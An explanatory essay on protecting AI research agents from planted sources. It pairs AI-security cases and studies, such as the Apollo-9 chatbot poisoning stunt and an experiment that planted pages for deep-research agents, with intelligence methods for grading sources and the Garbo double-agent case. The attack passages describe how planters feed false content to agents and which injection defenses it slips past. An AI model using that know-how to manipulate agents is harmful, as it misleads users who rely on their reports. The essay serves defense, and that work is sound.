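# Source grading and deception detection for AI research agents

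## Research agents, planted sources and what intelligence services offer

A research agent is a language-model system that plans searches, reads sources and writes a cited report with little human steering. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer one called Deep Research. People tend to treat the reports as findings, so anyone who can get the agent to read a page may be able to shape them. A planted source is material that someone places for that purpose. Intelligence services have dealt with planted sources for decades and have developed procedures for grading sources, testing whether reports really confirm one another, and noticing when an opponent is trying to mislead them. Those procedures may help research agents too.

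The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed a simple example of planting, using chatbots that search the web, in its 2026 consumer-rights gala. The gala airs every 15 March and exposes bad business practice. For the 2026 edition, an industry insider bought software called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on a shopping site. GEO, or generative engine optimization, means writing or spreading web content so that AI systems will retrieve, cite or recommend it. The insider invented a fitness wristband called Apollo-9, with features such as "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level" battery life. The software turned these details into more than a dozen promotional articles.

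Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* carries the broadcaster's text and gives the fullest timeline. First the program posted two articles to accounts that the insider had ready. Two hours later he asked one AI model what the Apollo-9 was like. Citing one of that morning's articles, the model repeated the invented features and suggested the wristband for older users and health enthusiasts. Over the next three days the program posted 11 more articles: eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and one "user review". The insider then asked for a smart health wristband without naming any, and two models listed the Apollo-9 near the top. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) gives the same sequence in English.

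The second result is more worrying because a general request pits the fabricated pages against everything written about real wristbands, whereas a question about a nonexistent product by name will turn up only the fabricated pages. Some press coverage conflated the two results. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that two models recommended the wristband "within hours" of more than a dozen articles going up. According to the broadcaster, hours were enough when the question named the wristband, but the recommendations came after three days of further posting.

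CCTV did not name the chatbots, as Jungco (2026) points out in *China Probe*, and its text does not give the exact rank or say how many models and questions the insider tried. Without a count of failures, readers cannot calculate a success rate. ByteDance said its Doubao chatbot was unaffected, and Alibaba said much the same of the core reasoning of its Qwen model, but neither statement establishes whether the insider tested that company's model. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, competition-law scholars at Nankai University, explain in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026) that the output of these systems varies by chance, so one answer cannot establish an effect and a tester has to ask many times over a period. They also note that GEO is not in itself unlawful; a firm that publishes true, checkable facts about itself is doing ordinary marketing.

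The case shows that this can happen, and quickly, but not how often. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain described a similar but smaller stunt in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He said he put one article on his own website naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, and that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. A Business Insider reporter tried to take his title with an article of her own, but failed. Germain guesses that more pages repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated it to say it was untrue.

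The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* reports that most chatbots came to describe the Apollo-9 as fake, but that some users were still getting it as a recommendation a day after the broadcast. Published estimates of the trade's size are hard to use because the Star cites a figure of almost 35 billion yuan for China's GEO industry in 2025, and Jungco cites one of about 250 million.

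### Where outside content enters

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey and experiment from Peking University, divides a research agent's work into planning, retrieval, weighing evidence and writing.

During planning, the agent breaks the user's question into smaller ones and writes search queries. Outsiders do not influence these first queries, but the agent bases later ones on what it has read, so a page it reads early can determine what it searches for next. Luo and colleagues tested this in an offline sandbox. They planted pages about an invented measure of product quality, and in 72% to 88% of runs the agent went on to search for that measure by name.

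Retrieval exposes a research agent to planted sources more than any other step. The agent queries a search engine, picks from the results and fetches pages, sometimes tens or hundreds of times in one job. Other companies rank the results, anyone can write the pages, and the text goes straight into the material the model works from.

When it weighs evidence, the agent drops duplicates, settles conflicts and decides what to believe. A planter can still influence this step without adding anything new, because the pages already fetched look authoritative and seem to agree with one another. The insider in the Apollo-9 case said he wanted many articles from varied angles so that the models could cross-check them. Luo and colleagues find that most systems have no explicit procedure for this step and rely on the model's implicit sense of authority, consistency and date to judge credibility. This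 is the gap that intelligence procedures are best suited to fill.

When the agent writes its report, it cites any planted claim that has survived so far and places it among dozens of sound ones. A careful reader can follow the citation and confirm that the source contains the claim, but that doesn't make the claim true. If somebody then publishes the report, later agents can find the claim there too.

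The Apollo-9 chatbots answered shopping questions and did not write long reports, so applying the lesson to research agents takes some inference. Many rounds of searching can dilute the effect of a single bad page, or multiply it if the page steers the agent's plan. Luo and colleagues coded 34 security studies in this area and found none that tested source planting from start to finish on a commercial deep-research product. Such a test would put false material in front of real users.

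### False evidence, injected instructions and honest mistakes

Prompt injection is planted text that gives an agent instructions, such as a line on a web page, perhaps invisible to human readers, telling any AI system to rank a certain product first. Planted evidence instead gives the agent a false or slanted reason for a conclusion, such as made-up test results in which that product wins.

Honest errors and planted falsehoods may do the same damage to a report, but they call for different checks. Germain's interviewer recalled an honest error, the early Google answer that recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza. The system had picked up something wrong, but nobody was trying to manipulate it. Honest mistakes tend to point in different directions, while planted falsehoods all support one conclusion. The person planting them can also supply supporting pages and change them when a check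 begins to catch them.

The field does not consistently distinguish hidden instructions from false content. China Media Project describes the trade behind the Apollo-9 as "embedding hidden instructions", although the broadcaster's account shows only false advertising copy. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents, extends "indirect prompt injection" to content that merely misstates facts. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) also treats both under one heading, but separates explicit commands from framings that "nudge the agent's interpretation". It adds that for a research agent "the corpus is the input", since the agent's job is to read what strangers have written.

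Most existing defenses guard against planted instructions rather than false claims. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) describes two of them. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the developer's instructions, and it cut the success rate of injection attacks from over 50% to below 2%. DataSentinel adds its own instruction and flags any input that overrides it. Neither can detect a false statement that a factory shut in May, because the statement contains no instruction and is the kind of information the agent was looking for. To reject it, a defense would need information about the factory or whoever wrote the page.

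Luo and colleagues tested this directly by having a model read every fetched page and discard any that tried to command an AI. This detector cut the share of reports naming the planter's product as top pick from 3.1% to zero when the pages had an added line addressed to AI assistants. It flagged none of the pages about the invented quality measure, so the share for those stayed at 20%. Luo and colleagues conclude that security for research agents is closer to "a problem of information credibility and evidential reasoning" than to keeping instructions apart from data.

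The agents themselves seem to have a similar gap in noticing manipulation. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.5 flagged manipulation most often when the planted content targeted their objective, and least often when it misstated the situation or what they were observing.

False evidence also often fails. In the Peking University sandbox, pages that just declared the planter's product the best made it the top pick in at most 6% of runs, because most other pages contradicted them. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites a test of eight code-reviewing models in which planted comments saying the code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts.

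### How a planted page reaches the agent

Luo and colleagues rank planters by what they can control. The weakest can only publish their own pages. They don't know what the agent will search for and can't control how the results are ranked, so they depend on the agent finding their pages. The Apollo-9 articles and Germain's hot-dog page were planted this way. This method works best when little else exists on the subject, which is one reason an obscure product or a small firm is an easier target than the ideas of Plato.

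A planter with more access edits a page that others already trust, such as a forum thread, a question-and-answer site or an encyclopedia entry. The edit inherits the page's search ranking and reputation, so a rule against new or unknown websites will not catch it. Very little text may be enough. In one simulated test that Luo and colleagues review, a change of about 13 words to a single page led 38% to 51% of reports to cite it.

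Some people who plant sources can insert a result directly into an agent's search, through an advertising slot, a compromised intermediary or a bad search tool, so they do not need to rank well. If they can add a result to every search the agent makes, they can also supply the second and third pages that seem to confirm the first.

Of the 34 studies in the survey, 23 assume a planter who publishes pages, three assume one who edits other people's pages, and two assume one who controls search results. A defense with good test results has therefore most likely been tested against the weakest of the three, the planter who publishes pages.

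### What an intelligence service does with a report

Intelligence services divide the handling of a report into collection, evaluation and analysis. Collectors obtain the report from a human source, an intercepted message or a photograph. Evaluators examine how it came to exist, including whether the source could have known what he claims, whether everyone along the chain quoted him correctly, what he wants, and whether an opponent could be feeding him information. Analysts compare what remains with other reports and judge what is probably going on. This separation keeps evaluators from trusting a source because its report is exciting. A research agent usually does all three steps in one pass with one model, so the content of a page influences whether the agent trusts it.

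Not all of this carries over to the web, partly because an agency can often question its source. A case officer, the official who handles a human source, can ask the source how he learned something or test him with a question whose answer the agency already knows. A research agent can't question a press release, so it has to investigate indirectly, by looking for who published the release and when, and what else the same publisher has put out.

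An agency also reads far fewer sources. According to excerpts from Lord Butler's report on British intelligence about Iraqi weapons, printed in Fox News' *Raw Data*, primary human sources in Iraq "remained few" before the war. An agency can spend weeks on each source. Deep-research products may visit hundreds of pages in minutes, which leaves only moments for each page but gives the agent more chances to find an independent account. The agent's difficulty is usually telling whether its many pages come from independent sources.

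### Weighing a report by odds

Analysts need some way to say how far a report should move them, and Bayes' rule provides one. Its odds form is short:

R = P × L

P is the prior odds, meaning the odds in favour of one hypothesis over another before the new evidence. R is the revised odds. L is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is. Jack Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes CIA-sponsored trials of the rule, held while he was an analyst there. In his example, foreign troops move to a border. If an analyst thinks this movement is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, L is 2. In the trials, the analysts judged only L for each new item and a machine did the multiplying, on the theory that people are better at judging one piece of evidence than at combining many.

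Take prior odds of 1 to 9, which is one chance in ten, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3:

1/9 × 3 = 3/9 = 1/3

The revised odds are 1 to 3, or one chance in four. A likelihood ratio of 1 would have left the odds unchanged, however striking the evidence looked.

Zlotnick thought false evidence "perhaps the most difficult problem area" for the method. An analyst has to judge both what a report would mean if accurate and how likely it is to be accurate, and the analyst's existing beliefs influence the second judgment. Zlotnick suggests that some analysts in 1962 might have doubted Cuban refugees who described missiles near Havana because they doubted that Moscow would do anything so foolish. The evidence is the appearance of the report, not the event it describes. A report that a factory has closed can appear because the factory closed, because somebody made a mistake, or because somebody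 wanted people to think it had closed. The more likely a mistake or deception is, the closer L comes to 1.

An invented case will serve to try the procedures out. A user asks a research agent whether a certain chemical plant has closed. Before the agent reads anything, the odds that it has are 1 to 9. The agent then finds five items:

- **A.** A company filing that mentions no closure.
- **B.** A press release announcing the closure, on a website six weeks old.
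- **C.** A trade-press story that rests on B.
- **D.** A forum comment that repeats B.
- **E.** A local newspaper item about new hiring at the plant.

Three of the five pages support closure, one points against it and one doesn't address it. None of them contains an instruction to an AI system, so a filter for prompt injection would let them all through.

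## Rating the source and the claim separately

The Admiralty Code is a two-character grade that NATO members attach to intelligence reports. The letter, from A to F, rates source reliability, which is how far the evaluator trusts the source based on its record, access and motives. The number, from 1 to 6, rates information credibility, which is how likely the report is to be true based on its content and its fit with other evidence. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the code during the Second World War, according to *The effect of source reliability and information credibility* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025). NATO and the US Army later adopted it.

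The two tables below use the labels from NATO's 2016 doctrine. The meanings paraphrase the definitions in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024), which takes them from military manuals.

| Letter | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about the source's authenticity, trustworthiness or competence, and a spotless record |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubts, and a record of mostly valid information |
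| C | Fairly reliable | Some doubts, but the source has given valid information before |
| D | Not usually reliable | Serious doubts, but the source has given valid information before |
| E | Unreliable | The source lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competence, and has a record of invalid information |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | No basis for a judgment |

| Number | Label | Meaning |
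|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completely credible | Independent sources confirm the report, and it fits other information |
| 2 | Probably true | Nobody has confirmed it, but it fits other information |
| 3 | Possibly true | Nobody has confirmed it, and it agrees with some of the other information |
| 4 | Doubtful | Nobody has confirmed it; it is possible, but there is no other information on the subject |
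| 5 | Improbable | Nobody has confirmed it, and other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | No basis for a judgment |

The definitions overlap when the evaluator has no other information on the subject of a report, as when a web research agent reads the first page it has found about an obscure product. Under the wording above, the report gets a 4, labelled "doubtful". NATO's 2003 standard reserved 6 for new information that offers no basis for comparison, so under that wording the same report gets a 6.

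An evaluator close to the report's collection assigns the two characters. An analyst elsewhere reads them and may never learn who the source was.

An A3 report comes from a source that has always been reliable, but other information supports the report only in part. The analyst would want to know how the source learned this. A C1 report comes from a source about which there are some doubts, but independent sources confirm the report, so the analyst can rely on it without relying on the source. F6 means that the evaluator had no basis for judging either the source or the report. An F6 report may be excellent, although the grade looks like the worst possible because F comes after E and 6 after 5.

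Under NATO doctrine, evaluators should consider reliability and credibility "independently of each other". Merging the two ratings would lose information. With a single mark, a trusted source's report that contradicts everything else (A5) and a story that several others confirm from a source with a bad record (E1) might both end up in the middle. But somebody should go back to the A5 source with urgent questions, while the E1 story can go into the analysis.

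British police use a shorter scheme with three grades for the source: reliable, untested and not reliable. Its five grades for the information depend mostly on how the source came to know it, for example directly or at second hand, and the last is "suspected to be false". The Admiralty Code has no grade for how the source knows something or for suspected falsehood.

### How officers assign the grades

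In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace published a study of the grades that American officers gave during an Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports carried a grade. According to Icard, 608 of the 695 grades (87%) were on the diagonal of the code (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), and 518 were B2. More than half of the 36 possible combinations, including C1, never appeared. In 75 of the 87 grades off the diagonal, officers rated the source higher than the claim.

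Some clustering is reasonable. Samet (1975) points out in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* that an evaluator who knows nothing else about a report can only expect it to be as accurate as its source usually is. The counts don't show whether the ratings match for this reason or because evaluators habitually copy one into the other. Either way, when three grades in four are B2, an analyst learns very little from seeing a B2.

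Samet also describes a follow-up by Baker and Mace, in which officers on an intelligence course graded reports that the school had also graded. The officers' letters differed from the school's about 15% of the time and their numbers about 49%. Baker and Mace then gave officers a flow diagram of simple questions meant to lead to the right grade, and saw no improvement. Adding a checklist to a language model's prompt may not fix its grading either, although a model may grade badly for different reasons.

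The influence seems to run mainly from source to claim. According to Kelly and colleagues' account of *The structure of combat intelligence ratings* (Miron, Patten and Halpin, 1978), officers treated the reliability of the source as a clue to the credibility of the report, and not the reverse. An analyst who then weighs both the letter and the number counts the source's reputation twice. A planter who edits a page that people already trust would benefit twice, because the page's reputation leads to a good letter and the letter raises the number. A research agent that assigns both ratings in one pass, with the publisher's name and the claim in front of it, could easily make the same mistake.

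### How readers interpret the grades

Samet tested how people use the grades, with 37 US Army captains who were close to finishing an intelligence course. In one task, the captains knew that an enemy would attack one of two camps, and had one report naming each. The reports differed only in their grades, such as A3 for camp X and C1 for camp Y. In each of the 100 pairs, one report had the better source rating and the other had the better claim rating. The captains chose the report with the better claim rating 72% of the time, and 78% when they repeated the task two weeks later.

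The captains also estimated the probability that a report with each grade would prove true. The averages were 0.74 for A3, 0.87 for C1, about 0.75 for E1 and below 0.4 for A5. A drop of two letters reduced their belief roughly as much as a drop of one number. In the questionnaire at the end, only two of the 37 preferred the source rating to the claim rating if they could know just one.

The captains disagreed about what independence meant. Ten answered as though one rating gave no clue to the other, which is what a statistician would mean by the word. The other 27 expected good letters to go with good numbers, and 24 of the 37 said they could not truly judge the two independently. The doctrine is partly to blame, because its instruction to rate the two independently makes sense as a rule about what evidence to use, but not as a prediction that the grades will be unrelated. An evaluator can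 base the letter on the source's past and the number on other evidence about the event, and still find that the two usually agree, because good sources are usually right.

Kelly and colleagues report that when Samet compared the captains' choices with their probabilities, about a third of the comparisons were ambiguous or inconsistent. A comparison was inconsistent if, for example, a captain picked the A3 report as more likely but later gave C1 the higher probability, and ambiguous if the captain gave both the same probability. The figure probably understates how consistent the captains were, because Samet had left out all the easy pairs, in which one report was better on both ratings, and some of the remaining pairs were nearly ties. A3 and C2, for example, had the same average probability, 0.74.

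The differences between captains are harder to excuse. The captains ranked the grades in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 between captains, but they disagreed about the probability each grade implied. Estimates ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 for both a "fairly reliable" source and a "possibly true" report. An evaluator who writes C3 therefore can't know how strongly the reader will believe the report.

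Analysts may also interpret mismatched grades less consistently. In two small experiments by Mandel and colleagues (2023), 57 analysts in all judged the same grades twice, and their answers seemed to change more for mismatched grades such as A5 and E1 than for matched ones such as A1 and E5. If so, evaluators would have a reason to keep the two ratings matched.

Kelly and colleagues, who include Mandel, ran another study with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. Each person saw six grades with no report attached. For each grade, they used sliders from 0 to 100 to judge how accurate, informative and trustworthy a report with that grade would be, and how likely they were to use it. They answered every question twice except the one on trustworthiness.

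The earlier result did not hold up. The analysts were steadiest on partly mismatched grades such as A3 and C1 and least steady on matched ones, while the differences among the public were small. Kelly and colleagues trace the 2023 finding to its scoring rule, which tended to produce smaller errors for answers near the ends of the scale. People give A1 and E5 extreme answers, so the rule made those grades look steadier. The new rule has a mild bias in the other direction and may have made matched grades look unsteady. A fairer comparison uses C3, a matched grade that people place near the middle. In the 2023 data, answers for C3 were significantly steadier than those for E1 but not significantly steadier than those for A5. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. An evaluator who thinks a report deserves C1 has no good reason to avoid that grade for the reader's sake.

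The wording of the question made a clearer difference. People gave more weight to the source's letter when Kelly and colleagues asked how trustworthy the information was, and weighted the two ratings about equally when asked how accurate it was, except that the analysts put E1 somewhat above A5. Samet's captains had given much more weight to the claim's rating, perhaps because they had a concrete event to predict. If language models respond to wording in the same way, an agent asked whether a page is "trustworthy" will rate the publisher when the user needs a rating of the claim.

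### Replacing the grades with numbers

Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that current methods "mask rather than effectively guide subjectivity". They would replace fixed all-purpose scales with guidelines that suit the context. Evaluators would estimate the numerical probability that the information is accurate, work with the analysts who use it, and evaluate it again when new information arrives. Re-evaluation is needed because a grade records only what the evaluator knew at the time. A report that deserved a 2 on Monday may deserve a 5 on Tuesday if a contradictory report comes in.

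The idea of using numbers dates back to at least 1970, when NATO's intelligence staff wrote in a letter, cited by Samet, that numbers would cross language barriers and suit computers. Samet wanted to replace the two ratings with a single probability that the claim was true, because the claim rating influenced readers much more than the source rating and the two were often correlated. He would still have kept a running record of each source's reliability, possibly with separate figures for different kinds of information, to help the people who manage collection.

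Using numbers reduces the ambiguity of probability words. Icard cites an experiment in which people gave the word "improbable" an average probability of 0.17, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 0.70. Numbers also make it possible to check evaluators. If an evaluator marks a hundred reports as 70% likely to be true, about seventy should turn out to be true. Running the same check on a hundred reports graded B2 would require first deciding what B2 means.

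They also allow arithmetic that people do badly by intuition. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, gave 22 newly trained Army image interpreters a series of problems about two urns, one holding mostly red balls and the other mostly blue, in mirror-image proportions. An agent who told the truth a stated percentage of the time reported the colors of balls drawn from one urn, and the interpreters had to give odds on which urn it was.

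Take a single ball, urns split 95 to 5, and an agent who is 60% reliable. He reports red. That can happen because the ball was red and he told the truth, or because it was blue and he lied, and the correct calculation adds the two together:

Mostly red urn: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

Mostly blue urn: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.41

L = 0.59 / 0.41 ≈ 1.4

From a perfectly reliable agent, the same report would have a likelihood ratio (L) of 19. Of the 21 men whose answers Johnson analyzed, 20 said they had worked out odds for the sample and then multiplied them by the agent's reliability. In this example that gives 19 × 0.6, or 11.4, which is about eight times too high. Across the whole experiment, the men generally inferred too little from the reliable agents' reports and too much from those of the least reliable agent.

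Doubt about a source weakens strong evidence far more than people expect. A leaked closure order would be nearly conclusive if genuine, but it provides almost no evidence if its source is right only slightly more often than wrong. An agent that discounts the order by only about a third makes the same mistake as the image interpreters.

However, confusing a probability of truth with a likelihood ratio can do more harm than a vague letter. Suppose an evaluator marks the press release in the chemical-plant case as 75% likely to be true, which is odds of 3 to 1. An agent might take the 3 as L and, starting from odds of 1 to 9, arrive at a 25% chance that the plant has closed. But the evaluator may have meant that the chance is 75% after accounting for everything, including how rarely plants close. To move the odds from 1 to 9 to 3 to 1, the release would need an L of 27. If the agent then multiplied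 that 27 by the likelihood ratios for other evidence the evaluator had already considered, it would count that evidence twice. An evaluator should therefore report L or say what went into the probability.

A well-defined L can still be a guess. Suppose, for illustration, that if the plant had closed there would be a 30% chance of finding a release like this one. The agent then has to estimate the chance of finding it if the plant were open, through error or invention:

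| Chance of the release if the plant is open | L | Revised chance that it has closed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 40% |
| 10% | 3 | 25% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 14% |

All three estimates seem plausible, and the agent has no data to choose between them. If it reports "25%", a reader will take that for a measurement. Reporting a range of 14% to 40%, and explaining why it is so wide, is more honest and still useful, because even the top of the range is below 50%.

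Johnson's formula also assumes that the agent's lies don't depend on which urn is in play. That is reasonable for a careless source but not for a planter. Someone who wants people to believe that the plant has closed will publish the release whether it has closed or not. The release is then equally probable either way, so L is 1, however accurate the publisher has been on other subjects.

Irwin and Mandel are right that numbers are better than letters for stating how much a report should change the reader's belief. But a single number doesn't show the reasons behind it. A figure of 50% may mean that strong evidence points both ways or that there is no evidence, whereas the grades C3 and F6 distinguish these cases. An agent would do best to record the grade's letter and number as its reasons and give L as a range.

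### Where deliberate deception would go

Neither scale has a grade for suspected deliberate deception. The letter definitions mention authenticity and trustworthiness, but a source can get an E either for lying or for making honest mistakes. A 5 means that other information contradicts the report, which is also true of many surprising reports that are accurate.

Successful deception may even earn a good grade. A controlled source, such as a double agent, is one whose reports the opponent chooses. The opponent can let the source build a good record with true but harmless reports, then shape a false one to fit what the analysts already believe. The good record earns the source a B and the fit with other information earns the report a 2, so the false report is graded B2, the most common grade in the 1968 exercise.

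Icard offers a partial remedy. He reconstructs the code in formal logic, first using the number to rank how plausible the claim is, then using the letter to move the claim up or down that ranking. This is closer to how Samet's captains read the grades than the official doctrine is. He also sorts messages into nine types, by whether the content is true, false or indeterminate and whether the source is honest, dishonest or imprecise. A false report is misinformation if the source is honest and an "objective lie" if the source is dishonest. A source who says the opposite of what he believes, and happens to be right, has told a "subjective lie". Icard ranks misinformation above the subjective lie, even though the subjective lie is true, because the liar meant to deceive.

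These types include lies, but they don't help anyone detect one. An evaluator who already knew whether the content was true and the source honest would hardly need a grade. The types are useful in practice because they record honesty separately from accuracy. An agent could do the same by adding a third field to the letter and number, for either "no sign of deception found" or a specific reason for suspicion. The British grade "suspected to be false" partly does this, but it doesn't distinguish a suspected lie from a suspected mistake.

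### Grading the chemical-plant sources

The five items in the chemical-plant case are labelled A to E. These labels are unrelated to the letter grades, so the table also includes a name for each item. Suppose the agent has looked up the past work of the company, the trade publication and the local newspaper, and found that the company's earlier filings were sound but the archives of the other two contained a few errors.

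| Item | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company filing (A) | B, no number | The filing does not mention closure, so there is no claim about it to rate |
| Press release (B) | F4 | The website is six weeks old and has no record; nothing independent supports the closure |
| Trade-press story (C) | C4 | The publication has a fair record, but this story rests on the press release |
| Forum comment (D) | F4 | The writer is unknown and repeats the press release |
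| Local newspaper item (E) | C3 | The claim here is about hiring, and it agrees with some of what else the agent knows |

The trade-press story shows why it helps to keep the two ratings separate. An agent that let the publication's reputation influence the second rating would write C2 or C3. An agent that took the press release and the forum comment as confirmation would write C1, even though all three pages come from one announcement. C4 means that a fairly reliable publication printed a claim that nobody has independently supported.

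The filing shows a limit of the code. Evaluators grade statements, but the evidence here is that the filing doesn't mention a closure. A likelihood ratio can handle this, because the agent can estimate how likely the company would be to leave out a closure that had happened. The omission is strong evidence against closure if the law required the company to disclose it, but no evidence if the filing predates the supposed closure. The local newspaper's C3 covers only the claim that the plant is hiring. The agent has to judge separately how far hiring counts against closure, since companies sometimes hire contractors to dismantle a plant.

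If the agent had not looked anything up, every source in the table would be an F. F is the right grade for most unfamiliar web pages, because grades A to E describe a source's record, and an agent visiting a website for the first time has not seen its record. A professional design, a confident tone and a detailed "about us" page are not a record, and someone planting false information can supply all three.

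A system that offers the agent only A to E, or that treats F as a failure to finish the task, therefore leaves it no truthful answer when it has no basis for judging a source. If the agent answers C, it asserts that the source "has provided valid information in the past", in the words of the definition. If it then explains the grade, it has to invent that past as well. No experiment seems to have measured how often models do this.

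Samet complained that F and 6 give evaluators "an easy way out" of difficult judgments, and an agent that put F on everything would be no more informative than officers who put B2 on everything. One answer is to require the agent to note what it looked for with each F, such as earlier publications, a named owner or a registration date. Readers may also misunderstand the letter. Icard reviews experiments in which people assigned "cannot be judged" a probability between those for the favorable and unfavorable grades. Such readers would see an unknown page as moderately reliable, and so would trust a new planted site too much. The final report should therefore spell out "no record found" and leave the letter in the agent's notes.

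Grading a page by the kind of site it is on gives a reasonable first guess about a typical page, but it doesn't assess the particular publisher. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in language models that search the web, scores kinds of source separately for each subject. For programming questions, developer communities get 5, official documentation 4, companies' own documentation 3 and individual blogs 2. Scoring by subject allows for the fact that a forum can be the best source on one subject and a poor one on another. But if the agent took the press release for an ordinary company page, it would give the release an ordinary company's score, even though it knows only that the website is six weeks old.

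## Judging a source by its record

The letter in an Admiralty grade depends on what the evaluator has found out about the source. Intelligence services call this validation. It usually starts with access, meaning whether the source was in a position to learn what he reports. A clerk in a shipping office may know when a convoy sails, but if he explains the admiral's reasons, his case officer should ask who told him. The officer also compares the source's earlier reports with what later proved true, and considers his motive. A source who needs money has a reason to keep reporting even when he has no information, and a source who volunteers may have been sent by an opponent. The officer may also slip in a few test questions.

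People who don't run the source should then review the case, because a case officer who has spent years on a source wants him to be genuine. CIA director John Deutch made this change after the Ames spy scandal of 1994. In his *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* (1995), he said analysts and counterintelligence officers, whose job is to catch opposing spies, would help validate sources "from the very beginning of cases". He also promised to stop rewarding officers for the number of sources they recruited.

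An opponent who controls a source can prepare the source for nearly all of these checks. The opponent can arrange real access, invent a motive, supply the right answers to test questions and provide enough true reports to earn trust. British intelligence did much of this to Germany during the Second World War.

### How MI5 built up Garbo

In 1941 Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who loathed Nazism, approached the British authorities in Madrid and Lisbon three times, and they turned him away each time. He then persuaded German intelligence to recruit him as a spy in England, but went to Lisbon instead and wrote his reports there, using a guidebook, reference books and a few magazines. *Agent GARBO*, MI5's own account of the case, quotes his mistaken claim that men in Glasgow "would do anything for a litre of wine". Anyone who knew the city's drinking habits would have been suspicious. The Germans could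 have tested their source by checking this claim against what was already known about Glasgow, but they apparently didn't notice the mistake.

Pujol reached London in April 1942, and MI5 took him over under the codename Garbo. He joined the Double Cross System, in which German agents under British control sent Germany whatever the British wanted it to read. J. C. Masterman, the Oxford historian who wrote the official report on the system, claimed that through it the British "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". Pujol and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented 27 sub-agents and wrote the Germans 315 letters, averaging 2,000 words each.

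MI5's first aim was to make the Germans trust Garbo. One of his sub-agents reported seeing a convoy leave the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage, which was true. The letter was postmarked well before the Allies landed in North Africa in November 1942, but MI5 had timed it to arrive too late for the Germans to act on it. The Germans told Garbo that his last reports were "magnificent". An evaluator who only checks whether each report was true would give this one full marks, but it should have added very little to Garbo's credibility, because the British lost nothing by sending it.

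MI5 used the same method for D-Day. On 5 June 1944, Garbo told the Germans to listen for an urgent message at three the next morning. He planned to report that troops at a camp in Southampton had received embarkation kit and vomit bags and were about to leave for France. The German radio operator failed to come on the air. German intelligence trusted Garbo more once it realized what it had missed, and he complained bitterly about the operator's negligence.

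On 9 June he sent the false report that all this had led up to. He said that the First US Army Group, under General Patton, was still in south-east England, and that the Normandy landings were a diversion before the main attack on the Pas de Calais. The army group's 11 divisions did not exist. According to MI5, the Germans kept 21 real divisions near Calais through July and August to defend against them. Field Marshal von Rundstedt overruled Rommel's proposal to move troops from there to Normandy. According to the official history of British wartime intelligence, which MI5 quotes, those divisions "really might have tipped the balance".

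Garbo's lie worked partly because Hitler had thought all along that Calais was the most likely target, and because other double agents supported the story. His reputation survived the lie. On 29 July, after seven weeks without a landing at Calais, the Germans told him that he had won the Iron Cross. They may have thought his prediction could still come true. Anyone who keeps a record of a source's predictions should therefore set a date after which each one counts as wrong if it hasn't come true.

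The Germans also extended their trust in Garbo to sub-agents they had never met. When they asked for someone to visit the Isle of Wight, MI5 thought a real agent would have found it difficult, if not impossible, to get in, so it invented a long story of a secret and dangerous crossing. The Germans believed it and thought more highly of the sub-agent afterwards. They could instead have taken the difficulty as a reason to doubt that he had gone.

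### The Cuban double agents

On 6 June 1987, a Cuban intelligence officer named Florentino Aspillaga drove from Czechoslovakia to Vienna and surrendered to American diplomats. The newspaper columnists Anderson and Van Atta reported in *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War* that he told the CIA nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion had been working for Fidel Castro. Their unnamed CIA sources said the agency had passed the double agents' fabrications on to Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan.

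A defector has reasons to exaggerate what he knows. A former American counterintelligence official told the Miami Herald at the time that Aspillaga sounded "more like a cop" than a major counterintelligence agent, and might be misleading the CIA. But Cuba's response supported his story. That summer, Cuban television broadcast a series about Cuba's double agents. According to *Castro's Secrets* (Coffey, 2012), a review in the CIA's own journal, it included film of CIA case officers, and then of their agents, at the places where they left material for each other. American officials dismissed the series as an attempt to endanger diplomats and distract from the defection, according to the Los Angeles Times (*Duped CIA, ‘Double Agents’ Claim*). Cuba had a motive to boast, but Cuba and Aspillaga had opposite interests and told much the same story, and the film is hard to explain if that story was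 false.

The number of agents is less certain. Painter (1992) gives 27 in *How the CIA burned its fingers*, a sympathetic review of a book published in Havana. Brian Latell, a former US National Intelligence Officer for Latin America, put it at about four dozen in a book that MercoPress (2012) and Coffey describe.

Some of these agents began as genuine CIA spies, but Cuba discovered and turned them. A source who passes every check when he is recruited can be working for the other side a year later, so a service has to repeat the checks. A website that changes owners needs to be checked again for the same reason. Cuba also placed candidates where CIA officers would find them. One defector told Latell that when Cuban intelligence learned that a case officer was interested in a particular person, "we'd beat them to the punch". The officer would then have believed he had chosen the source himself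 and had less reason to suspect a plant.

### Warnings that did not reach the reader

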